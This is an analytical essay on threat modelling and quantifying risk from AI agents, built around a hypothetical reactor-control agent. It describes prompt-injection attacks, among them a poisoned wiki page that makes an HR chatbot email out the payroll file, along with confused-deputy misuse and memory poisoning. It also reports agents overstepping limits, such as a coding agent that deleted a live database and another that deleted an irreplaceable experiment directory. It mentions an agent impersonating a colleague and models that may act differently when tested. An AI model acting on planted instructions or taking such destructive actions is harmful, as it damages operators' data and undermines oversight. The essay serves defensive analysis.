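Suppose an outsider must pay \$500 for a stolen contractor login, and everything else is free. A2 and B2 then cost \$500 each, and the formula gives \$1,000 for using them together. The real cost is \$500, because the same login works for both. A tree with shared steps can therefore make an attack look harder than it is. The cost also doesn't measure how likely anyone is to try, and the attacker in B2 still has to wait for a fault.

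### Why an agent can mistake data for an instruction

Every branch that starts with a message depends on the agent acting on that message. One way an attacker can make it do so is prompt injection, which here means planting an instruction in the message.

A language model generates its next step from one long sequence that contains the operator's goal, the standing rules, the latest temperature and the contractor's message. Developers label the parts and train models to prioritize the operator's, but this priority is a learned tendency that no software enforces. Databases once had a similar weakness, when text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately. Nobody has found an equally dependable separation for language models.

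Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude from live demonstrations and benchmarks that models don't reliably separate retrieved content from instructions. Boundary markers and reminders only partly fix this. *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper from Singapore, warns that no current measure guarantees that a model will resist injected instructions. It recommends accepting that an agent that reads untrusted data could be hijacked, and limiting what a hijacked agent could do.

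The discussion paper gives the example of an HR chatbot that reads a company wiki. An attacker edits a page about setting up laptops, adding a hidden instruction to email the payroll file to an outside address whenever payroll comes up. Later, an employee asks how to see a payslip on a laptop. The chatbot retrieves the page and sends the file. No firewall reacts, because the chatbot uses its normal email tool with valid credentials.

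Even a perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't stop the contractor's lie that the seal has been replaced, because the lie is data. To catch the lie, the plant needs another source of the same fact, such as the measured cooling flow.

### Borrowed permissions, lasting memory and other agents

The HR chatbot was what security specialists call a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing authority the attacker doesn't have. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that was allowed to write to a protected directory. A user told the compiler to write some output to the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file.

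*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national agencies, describes a modern version in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs show only actions by a trusted agent. In another scenario, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

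The ordinary access check worked in both scenarios, because the agent was allowed to do what it did. Software would also have to check who the agent was acting for. This is difficult when a single decision draws on an operator's goal, a technician's note and ten web pages.

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, which can make an intrusion last. Suppose the reactor's agent reads the contractor's message and notes that the pump can handle a faster feed. The operators later find the message, delete it and cancel the login, but the note remains. The next week, the agent reads the note as its own earlier conclusion, with nothing to show where it came from. Responders at the plant would have to search the agent's notes as well as its messages. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), release notes for a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, include new entries for planting material in an agent's long-term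 memory and in a single conversation.

Agents also read each other's output. If the pump contractor uses its own agent to write maintenance messages, an attacker could plant text in a manual that this agent reads, and the text could reach the reactor's agent without the attacker ever breaking into the contractor's systems. The contractor's agent would probably reword the text, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrases might find none. Signing messages prevents forgery by proving which agent sent them, but it doesn't show whether something had misled the sender.

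The damage a planted message can do depends partly on how developers arrange the agent. The Singaporean discussion paper points out that a looping agent takes in untrusted text on every pass, so planted instructions can build up. It also identifies a coordinator that handles both untrusted data and sensitive tools as a high-impact target. The reactor's agent is arranged this way. A safer design might have a model without tools read the messages and pass on only a pump number and a status from a fixed list. This would prevent the contractor from giving the agent orders, though the contractor could still lie about the status.

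### Threat frameworks for agents

Several organisations have published material to help analysts find such threats. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), which the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore released for public consultation, is an addendum to the agency's 2024 guidelines and is meant for people responsible for AI systems. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a list of ten risks for agents, released in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software weaknesses. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the ATLAS catalogue. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) set out MAESTRO, a method unrelated to the test suite of the same name.

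| Material | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | Checks five classes of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability |
| Singapore's addendum and discussion paper | Adds agent-specific controls to general guidelines, and traces how data moves through the workflow |
| OWASP's list for agents | Goes through ten common risks |
| ATLAS | Matches each step of a possible attack to a recorded technique |
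| MAESTRO | Divides the system into seven layers and looks for threats within and between them |

The six-agency guidance is the broadest of these. It includes some entry points that a conventional threat model would leave out, such as the written descriptions an agent uses to choose its tools. The agencies warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker could get a malicious tool chosen by describing it persuasively. The five classes overlap, so they work better as a checklist than as a way to sort findings. Excessive permissions, for example, come up under both privilege and design. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The reactor's owners would be going against this advice by using an agent at all.

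OWASP's list of ten risks is quick to use, and includes hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and people who approve harmful actions because the agent's explanation sounds convincing. In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks are not theoretical, but they name an incident for only six of them. The other four, which include forged messages between agents and failures that spread from one agent to the next, may be just as serious, but the post gives less reason to think so.

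MITRE's ATLAS catalogue labels an attack technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A team with little time can start with the realized techniques. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a project with companies helped update the catalogue and add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They also report that MITRE now updates it monthly.

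MITRE also used ATLAS to study incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. Its team mapped the incidents to techniques and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). Blocking one could stop several attacks. MITRE (2026) concluded that the most dangerous attacks may abuse trust, configuration and autonomy, and not just low-level software bugs. A scan for known bugs would therefore miss many attacks.

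The six agencies complain that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models focus on the models' own weaknesses and may miss attacks specific to agents. The criticism is fair for the older OWASP list, which has no separate category for memory or for communication between agents. It was already a little out of date for ATLAS, which by then included techniques for poisoning an agent's memory. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no direct match in ATLAS for an attack that spreads widely from agent to agent. ATLAS also covers only the AI part of a plant, so an analyst would need ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, for the rest. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's October release added AI-focused techniques and new ones for industrial control systems.

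MAESTRO is the closest to a full procedure. Analysts first divide the system into Huang's seven layers: the underlying model, data operations, the software framework, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the "ecosystem" in which agents meet users and other agents. They list the threats in each layer, look for threats that cross layers, rank them, plan mitigations, and then carry these out and keep watching. The search across layers is the most valuable part, because separate teams that each look after one layer could easily miss these threats. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and plants bad data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the next version of the model.

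However, none of MAESTRO's seven layers includes the tank. An analyst could follow the method faithfully and describe how someone might corrupt the cooling-flow data without recording that the reaction would then produce heat faster than the cooling could remove it. Many of the threats listed for the ecosystem layer, such as fake reviews and manipulated prices, apply to marketplaces and are irrelevant at a plant with one agent.

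Analysts have applied both approaches to OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which its community maintains, combines ATLAS with data flow diagrams and covers the agent, its connections to messaging apps and its marketplace for add-on "skills". The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis* ties threats to particular source files. It warns, for instance, that installed skills run with the agent's own permissions, and that full conversation logs stay on disk unless someone rotates them. Developers can act on findings like these right away, while an ATLAS analysis seems better suited to defenders who want to know what an attacker is likely to do next. *Overview*, a reference guide to MAESTRO, similarly presents the framework as a complement to OWASP's list of threats.

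A threat-modeling method only helps if someone applies it in time. Leath and Huang (2026) complain in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that developers are already running agents that have no threat model.

### What the 2026 survey covers

Dehghantanha and Homayoun screened about 100 works, mostly from 2023 to 2025, and read about 40 in full. They sorted attacks by seven goals, eight entry routes and five typical paths. They also graded each source from A, for peer-reviewed work with published materials or formal proofs, to D, for industry reports. The evidence is strongest for attacks through tools and retrieved documents. One study they cite found 19 flaws that let an attacker run code, spread across 11 agent frameworks. Evidence for defences between agents, or over an agent's whole life cycle, is mostly grade C, which covers preprints and similar work.

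They also note that few researchers have examined how an attacker stays hidden after getting in, or how subtle changes to retrieved text affect an agent. Shared test environments for tool misuse are only starting to appear. Of these gaps, the lack of research on hidden attackers matters most for the reactor, because a poisoned note in the agent's memory would be this kind of intrusion.

The survey proposes several measurements, including "privilege-escalation distance", the smallest number of steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

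$$\text{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} \text{dist}(u, \pi)$$

Here $U$ is the set of untrusted inputs, $\Pi$ is the set of privileged actions, and $\text{dist}$ is the length of the shortest chain of influence between them. At the reactor, a message influences the model and the model issues the feed command, so the distance is 2. Adding software that checks the cooling flow before each increase lengthens that path to 3 steps. But the model can still postpone a repair directly, so the minimum stays at 2, which shows that another path is open. The measure is crude because, unless someone assigns weights to the steps, a filter that an attacker can easily fool counts as much as a hardwired limit.

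### Harm without an attacker

The survey lists five adversaries, all of them people. It doesn't include the agent, which reflects the usual assumption in threat modelling that somebody wants to cause the harm.

An analyst who applied STRIDE to the week of the postponed repair and the Friday deadline would find no security threat, even though the tank overheated. There was no attacker, so there is no entry point to close. Nobody impersonated anyone, altered a reading or denied an action. No information leaked, the agent stayed available, and it used only its own permissions.

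Defenders of the newer frameworks could answer that these frameworks do cover such harm. The six-agency guidance isn't limited to attacks, as its example of the agent that maximises uptime shows. The Singaporean discussion paper has a passage on agents that misunderstand their users or end up with undesired goals. OWASP's tenth risk, "rogue agents", covers misalignment and self-directed action, and its example is a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a live database.

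But naming a risk doesn't give the analyst a way to trace it, and explanations of the risk tend to bring attackers back in. Huang lists misaligned goals as a gap in older methods, but illustrates them with a corrupted trading agent and poisoned data. The six agencies use "rogue agents" for agents that an attacker has compromised, which is nearly the opposite of OWASP's meaning. A team that compared the two documents could conclude that it had covered self-directed agents when it had covered only hijacked ones.

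The agencies seem to recognise the problem, since they also recommend STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec. An STPA team can find the postponed repair whether or not anyone meant to cause harm.

### The agent as an untrusted insider

A simpler way to keep threat modelling is to list the agent as an adversary. Companies already plan for employees who misuse legitimate access. Bishop Fox recommends treating agents as potential insider threats, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as one. The analyst then treats the agent's tool calls as entry points and doesn't need to know its motive. For example, an analyst can identify the hazard "the insider raises the feed while the pump is weak" without deciding whether the cause was a planted message, a misreading or Friday's deadline.

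This is a good reply, and it leads to useful safeguards. For example, the agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, which makes it harder for an agent to hide what it did.

The analogy is weaker for the safeguards that companies use for people. Fear of losing a job or going to prison may deter an employee, and colleagues may notice that something is wrong. The agencies warn that governance designed for humans doesn't always carry over to agents, yet they recommend trust scores that fall when an agent behaves oddly. A good record is some evidence about a person, whose loyalties usually change slowly, but an agent that has behaved well for a year can still follow a planted instruction in the next message it reads.

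Companies also guard against insiders by requiring two people to approve a risky action, assuming the two are unlikely to be corrupt in the same way. The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human when the stakes are high. But as with the second agent that approves feed changes, extra approvals add little protection if all the agents run on the same model.

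Insider programmes also usually look for behaviour that is forbidden or unusual. The reactor agent's postponement and its small feed increase are neither. An analyst can instead assume the agent is hostile and ask what it could do with every permission it has. A hostile agent with control of the feed could always do harm, so this analysis mainly supports taking away that control. It is less helpful for an owner who has decided to keep the agent and wants to know which ordinary combinations of steps are dangerous.

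Finally, an insider can cause harm by doing nothing. If the pump slows and the agent fails to cut the feed, the tank overheats without any suspicious command. Permissions that stop the agent from raising the feed can't make it lower the feed, so the plant needs another safeguard to do that.

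## Sequences of actions and the likelihood of harm

An owner who keeps the reactor's agent has to know which ordinary steps are dangerous in combination. Engineers have used fault trees since the 1960s and event trees since the 1970s to find such combinations. Both can also include probabilities, but people disagree about whether anyone can reliably estimate how likely an agent is to take a given action.

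### Three permitted steps

Suppose the owners let the agent postpone a pump repair once, raise the feed by up to 10% and lower the cooling flow by up to 10%. At the start of the week, the cooling can remove 125 units of heat for every 100 that the reaction produces.

On Monday the agent postpones the repair of a worn pump. On Tuesday it raises the feed rate by 10% to make up time. On Wednesday the tank is a little cool, which slows the reaction, so the agent lowers the cooling flow by 10%. By Thursday the pump delivers 10% less water because of the wear. The following summary of the week assumes, as a simplification, that heat production is proportional to the feed rate and heat removal to the water flow.

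| Changes in effect | Heat produced | Heat the cooling can remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 125 |
| Higher feed, lower cooling | 110 | 112.5 |
| Higher feed, worn pump | 110 | 112.5 |
| Lower cooling, worn pump | 100 | 101.25 |
| All three | 110 | 101.25 |

Suppose an agent makes three changes that together cause a tank to overheat, although any two of them are safe. A limit on each individual command can't prevent this, and a tester who tried the changes only in pairs would find nothing wrong.

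Agents in offices can cause harm in a similar way. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) describe an agent that reads customer records, saves them to a working file and emails the team a summary that includes the raw customer data. They ran an agent 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and tracked the most sensitive data it had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. From this they estimated how likely it was to move from one level of risk to another. In communication tasks, an agent at even a mild level of risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level.

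These figures depend heavily on the labels. The labelling rules used the agent's choice of tool and the sensitivity of its files, but not the content of its emails. An agent that removed the private details before sending a summary could still count as leaking them, which may partly explain why all 100 communication runs ended in a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every unsupervised agent eventually violates safety, but this follows from how they built the model. In the model, exposure to sensitive data can only go up, so even a small chance of a violation at each step eventually makes one certain. The difference between types of task is more useful, because it means the reactor's owners can't simply apply a rate measured on office agents.

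### Working back from the explosion

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault tree as a way to trace an unwanted event back to its causes through AND and OR gates. Fault trees use the same logic as attack trees but don't require anyone to intend the outcome.

The explosion is at the top of the reactor's fault tree. An AND gate sits below it, because the tank explodes only if the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it and the shutdown system also fails to stop the reaction. An OR gate joins the two possible causes of the excess heat. Either the pump stops completely, or a worn pump coincides with a high feed and a low cooling setting. The worn pump has another AND gate below it, because the seal must leak and the agent must postpone the repair.

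Analysts then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the explosion. This tree has two:

- The pump stops and the shutdown system fails.
- The seal leaks, the agent postpones the repair, raises the feed and lowers the cooling, and the shutdown system fails.

The longer cut set deserves at least as much attention as the shorter one here, although analysts usually worry more about short cut sets because fewer things have to go wrong. Three of the longer set's five events are choices by the same agent, and a tight deadline could prompt all three. Suppose the agent makes each choice in one week out of ten. If the choices were unrelated, all three would coincide in one week in a thousand. If the agent makes all three in the same weeks, when the deadline is tight, they coincide in one week in ten, a hundred times as often.

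### Working forward from the postponed repair

An event tree starts from an initiating event, the first event in a sequence that ends in harm unless something stops it. At each later point, the tree divides according to what happens next. The table follows the branch that leads to the explosion. Its probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the answer to every earlier question was yes.

| After the agent postpones the repair | Chance of "yes" | Outcome if "no" |
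|---|---|---|
| Does the pump weaken before the new repair date? | 20% | A late repair |
| Does the agent raise the feed while the pump is weak? | 50% | A smaller safety margin |
| Does it also lower the cooling? | 30% | A very small safety margin |
| Does the shutdown system fail? | 1% | An emergency stop and a spoiled batch |

If the agent postpones ten repairs a year, the tank overheats

$$10 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.3$$

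times a year, and explodes 0.003 times a year, or about once in 330 years. Nobody can check the second figure by waiting. But the tree also predicts an emergency stop about every three years, so if the plant has one every month, the owners know that some of the numbers are wrong.

The third probability is the easiest to get wrong. It is the chance that the agent lowers the cooling given that it has already raised the feed. If an analyst instead uses the rate for an ordinary week, say 5%, the estimated probability of an explosion will be one-sixth of the correct value.

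Carlucci and colleagues considered both kinds of tree for their study of loss of control and rejected them. They argue that the trees trace harm to the failure of individual parts and assume an identifiable triggering event. The first objection is a little too strong, because an analyst can put "the agent raises the feed" in the tree even though it isn't a failure. But the analyst must first learn from another source, such as STPA or a heat calculation, that the three steps are dangerous together. The second objection is better. The postponed repair is a convenient place to start, but another analyst could start with the Friday deadline or the day the owners widened the agent's limits. If a safeguard weakens gradually over a year, there may be no sensible first event.

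### A hundred steps at 1% each

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each of $N$ steps is correct with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance that a whole run is free of errors is $p^N$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so 37% of runs contain no error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that at this error rate the chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

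Now suppose that something catches and corrects 90% of the errors. The rate of uncorrected errors is then 0.1% per step, and

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

so about 90% of runs end without an uncorrected error. At 1,000 steps the figure is back to 37%. Catching nine errors in ten therefore lets the agent run ten times as long at the same risk.

Wang and colleagues treat the formula only as a baseline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, likewise calls it a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. Its estimates can be too high or too low, because errors depend on one another and most may not matter.

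*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of the dependence, based on 2,518 agent runs in which people had marked the mistakes.

| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

The software figures imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, about 25% of 28-step runs, the average length in that domain, would be error-free. Because the errors cluster, about 43% are. For the same number of errors, clustering produces more error-free runs but also more runs with several errors in a row. *The Horizon Gap* describes a similar pattern, in which runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. At the reactor, several errors in a row are much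 worse than the same number spread over a month.

A hard task will produce many errors even if none of them leads to another, so each error doesn't necessarily cause the next. Wang and colleagues make this point, but they also cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history made its later answers less accurate. Earlier errors therefore probably cause at least some of the later ones.

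The error rate can also change during a run. Many agents summarise their earlier steps to save space, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that a summary written to help with the task may leave out safety constraints that haven't come up yet. For example, if an agent is told on Monday not to raise the feed until someone has replaced the seal, that instruction could be missing from its summary by Thursday. Its chance of breaking the rule might then rise from almost zero to almost certain, and an error rate averaged over all steps would not show the change.

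### Harmless errors and late corrections

If each step independently has a 1% chance of an error, about 37% of 100-step runs contain no errors. But most errors are not dangerous. If one error in 50 is, the rate of dangerous errors is 0.02% per step, and about 98% of 100-step runs contain none. An owner who saw only the 37% might reject an agent that is reasonably safe, although a 2% chance of a dangerous error per run could still be far too high for a reactor.

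Success at the task is a poor guide to whether an agent caused harm. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted a large directory to make room. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

The assumption that something catches 90% of errors is also optimistic. After their first mistake, the agents in the same study solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use, a difference the researchers attribute to the feedback agents get. A coding agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong, even if it hasn't noticed its mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake only about one time in seven. A postponed repair at the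 reactor produces no error message, and by the time the temperature rises, the tank may already be close to thermal runaway.

Wang and colleagues looked at 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. In 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one example, an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question on the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The study is useful evidence about what goes wrong, but it can't show how often correction works because it leaves out runs in which an agent corrected its error and succeeded. Another limitation is that a language model did the labelling.

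The likelihood of harm also depends on how quickly an agent corrects its errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. The numbers are made up, but the model describes the reactor better than $p^N$ does, because it allows the agent to undo a mistake before it leads to failure.

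### Karim and colleagues' formula

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate model of this kind to produce a risk score. It first describes a failure as a path through seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computation, actuators, environment and time. At each layer on the path, something goes wrong in one of five ways; for example, data can be corrupted, or a computation can be late.

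Each path then gets a score,

$$R = \frac{F \times R_i \times E \times S \times A}{K}$$

Here $F$ is how often the threat occurs, $R_i$ how reachable the path is, $E$ how easy it is to exploit, $S$ how severe the final consequence is and $A$ how much the harm spreads along the way. $K$ measures how well the controls work:

$$K = \frac{\text{probability of catastrophe without the controls}}{\text{probability of catastrophe with them}}$$

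Both probabilities are for the same path and period. $K$ is 1 if the controls have no effect and 2 if they halve the chance of catastrophe.

In their main example, a warehouse robot has to stop in time to avoid a collision. A corrupted sensor signal leads to corrupted data, the computation runs late, the robot misses its deadline and it moves when it shouldn't. Over a period of 0.75 seconds, the probability of catastrophe with the controls is 0.506, and $K$ is 1.527. Without the controls, the probability is therefore

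$$0.506 \times 1.527 \approx 0.77$$

The controls reduce the chance of a catastrophe from about 77% to about 51%. The simulation starts with the fault already present, so this doesn't mean the robot crashes on half of its trips.

The robot's final score is 2,563,283, which includes a negligible penalty for time in a degraded state that nobody can observe. An agent that processes bank loans scores 966,412. Karim and colleagues say that the scores have no physical or monetary unit and are only for comparison. Giving the robot's score to seven digits is far too precise, since 5% of its simulated scores were above 6.7 million.

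The robot scores higher than the bank agent almost entirely because the researchers judged a collision to be worse than a mishandled loan, which is reasonable but doesn't require a Markov model. The robot's score is about 2.65 times the bank agent's, and the values the researchers assigned for severity and spread already differ by a factor of 2.64. The other terms almost cancel out.

Another drawback of using a ratio for $K$ is that controls that cut the chance of catastrophe from 77% to 51% get the same $K$ as controls that cut it from 0.77% to 0.51%. Unless the analyst accounts for that difference elsewhere in the formula, two very different systems can receive the same score. The paper's "composition theorem" doesn't help, because it proves only that every valid path has a well-defined score.

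$K$ is still the most useful part of the framework. It makes analysts compare the same path with and without a control, so a control that isn't on the path gets no credit. Encrypting the reactor's recipe might be a good idea, but its $K$ is 1 for the path to an explosion.

*R-BED* (2026) uses a simpler formula from Srivastava and Sah, which multiplies the chance of a failure by the chance that the failure leads to harm and by the severity of the harm. The paper warns that analysts have to disclose dependencies, shared causes and unobserved pathways. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm requires a failure. The agent's three permitted steps fit that assumption only if "failure" includes decisions that break no rule.

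### SaferAI's cyber risk models

The most detailed attempt to quantify AI risk comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The models cover attacks by people using AI rather than failures of AI agents, but the method is general.

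Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The researchers divide an attempt into steps taken from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. With invented numbers, 20 groups that each make 50 attempts a year, with three steps that succeed 70%, 50% and 40% of the time and damage of \$200,000 per success, would cause

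$$20 \times 50 \times (0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.4) \times \$200{,}000 = \$28 \text{ million a year}$$

The researchers first estimate these factors for a world without useful AI. They then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task. Nine security experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

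In the models' estimates, the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but the estimates varied widely. For the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The two gave similar probabilities but very different quantities, such as the number of attackers. Multiplying the estimates compounds these differences. If one person's estimate is twice another's for each of four factors, their results differ by a factor of 16.

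Some of the answers were also odd. One expert gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, however hard, and the language model sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge all this and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can still show where risk is rising and which defences to improve first, and that publishing a number lets critics say which part of it they reject. That last argument is a good one, because the 40% estimate is easier to dispute than a statement that "the risk is significant".

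In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues explain how finely to divide an attack into steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with benchmarks. But a model with five named steps leaves out any method that doesn't follow them, while an expert asked whether a state could break into a network can consider every method that has ever worked. The researchers also tested a reviewer by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging because it shows that one expert could spot false figures, but it doesn't show that the original figures were right.

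### Events that have never happened

Cyber attacks happen every day, so SaferAI had real cases on which to base its cyber models. Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of the method breaks down for loss of control, because there is no agreed way to divide it into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred to supply a base rate, and tests of a model's tendency to misbehave are too immature to use as inputs. This criticism comes partly from within SaferAI, since its researcher Jakub Kryś is an author of both this study and the cyber models. The methodology paper, which is meant to cover loss of control, also acknowledges that there is no baseline for it.

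*Dark Speculation* (2025) says that nobody can anticipate every pathway to extreme harm from AI. It proposes combining imagined scenarios with the kind of model that insurers use for rare losses. This can produce a numerical estimate, but only for the scenarios that somebody imagined.

Others look for a substitute for the missing base rate. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives models a score meant to predict loss of control and compares it with how often they fail in contained scenarios, for example by secretly pursuing another goal or undermining other agents. The paper uses contained scenarios because nobody can safely observe real loss of control. If the score predicts those failures, it can help rank models. It can't supply a yearly rate of loss of control outside the scenarios, because that rate depends on how often real situations resemble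 them.

The objection is strongest for catastrophes and weaker for smaller events. Since July 2026 there have been enough control incidents to count, and a company can count how often its own agent tries to exceed its limits. The reactor is easier still, because the analyst can work out from the chemistry what has to happen before the tank explodes, and there are failure records for pumps. The analyst still doesn't know how often the agent will make a particular choice, but tests can give at least a rough estimate.

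### An attacker doesn't roll dice

Probabilities work for pump failures because no one chooses when they happen. If the pump is badly worn in 5% of weeks and the agent raises the feed in 10% of weeks for unrelated reasons, the two coincide in 0.5% of weeks. But a dismissed contractor who can read the maintenance messages can wait until the pump is badly worn, then post the message that leads the agent to raise the feed. If the contractor attacks at all, the chance that the two coincide is close to 100%.

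Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where the first 100 failures help the attacker design the next attempt. A model that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. Attackers respond to defences too. If the plant blocks messages that raise the feed, messages that postpone repairs become more likely, so a safeguard that makes one branch of the tree safer can make another more dangerous.

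SaferAI's models include some of this, since they estimate the number of attackers and attempts separately from the chance of success. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't link these estimates, even though better odds would presumably attract more attackers. The cyber models also leave out defenders' responses. An estimate like this is best read as conditional on attackers continuing to behave as the experts expect, and it is likely to become outdated quickly.

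### When a ranking or a bound is enough

Many decisions can be made without estimating a probability. Removing the shutdown system's tests from the agent's calendar takes almost no effort, so the owners should do it whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million.

Other decisions need only a ranking. If the owners can afford one new safeguard this year, they can check which cut sets each option breaks. A ban on postponing pump repairs breaks the longer set. A backup pump that starts automatically might break both, which would make it the better choice if the costs are similar. A ranking can still depend on numbers, so the owners should vary those numbers within a plausible range and rely on the ranking only if the order holds.

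An upper bound on the likelihood of harm is enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer needs to know only that the rate is below this limit, not the exact rate. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and finance, combine probabilities with fixed requirements for the outcomes they regard as unacceptable.

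Tests can put an upper bound on how often the agent gives a dangerous command. If it gives none in 1,000 independent test runs, the true rate is below 0.3% per run, with 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the plant would need about 30,000 clean runs. These bounds apply only if the tests resemble real work and the agent doesn't behave differently when it is tested, and they don't account for an attacker.

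Exact figures matter for setting an insurance premium or comparing the agent's expected harm with the harm from the human operators it would replace, but the present numbers are weakest for these decisions.

The reactor's owners can avoid the hardest estimate by assuming the worst about the agent. Suppose its limits allow it to make the tank overheat at most once a week, or 50 times in a working year, and the owners will accept one explosion in 10,000 years. If the agent overheats the tank every time it can, the remaining safeguards may fail at most once in 500,000 demands:

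$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{50} = \frac{1}{500{,}000}$$

A shutdown system that fails one time in a hundred misses that target by a factor of 5,000. The owners can therefore see that they have given the agent too much control over the tank, even without knowing how it behaves near a deadline.

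## Limiting authority and adding independent protection

The reactor's owners can close that gap by taking away some of the agent's control over the tank or by adding safeguards that work whatever the agent decides. Process engineers usually try to reduce the danger before they add equipment to contain it. Koelemij turns this preference into a broader claim about AI, that risk comes from authority, not capability.

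### Capability and authority

An agent's authority, as distinct from its capability, is what it is permitted and able to change. Koelemij places authority on a scale. At the low end, an AI schedules maintenance or suggests production targets. Further along, it coordinates parts of the plant and influences how operators handle alarms. At the high end, it changes settings directly, and there is very little to stop a bad decision from overheating a tank.

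There are good reasons to accept the claim. Even a brilliant model can't overheat the tank unless it is connected to the plant, and a crude thermostat can do so if it is wired to the wrong valve. Authority is also easier to limit, because the owners could remove the feed command today but have no reliable way to make a model act carefully near a deadline.

The claim is too strong, though, as an account of where risk comes from. In the same essay, Koelemij writes more accurately that risk emerges when capability and authority combine. Capability can also increase authority, because authority includes whatever the agent can technically reach. For example, an agent that is good at finding forgotten passwords has more authority than its owners meant to give it.

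### Advice that people follow

The claim is hardest to support for an agent that has no permissions and only gives advice. Suppose the reactor's agent can only send recommendations to an operator, who enters the settings by hand. The table gives invented numbers for the dangerous feed increases that could result.

| Situation | Dangerous recommendations a year | Share the operator follows | Dangerous increases a year |
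|---|---|---|---|
| Fair adviser, careful operator | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Fair adviser, trusting operator | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Better adviser, trusting operator | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

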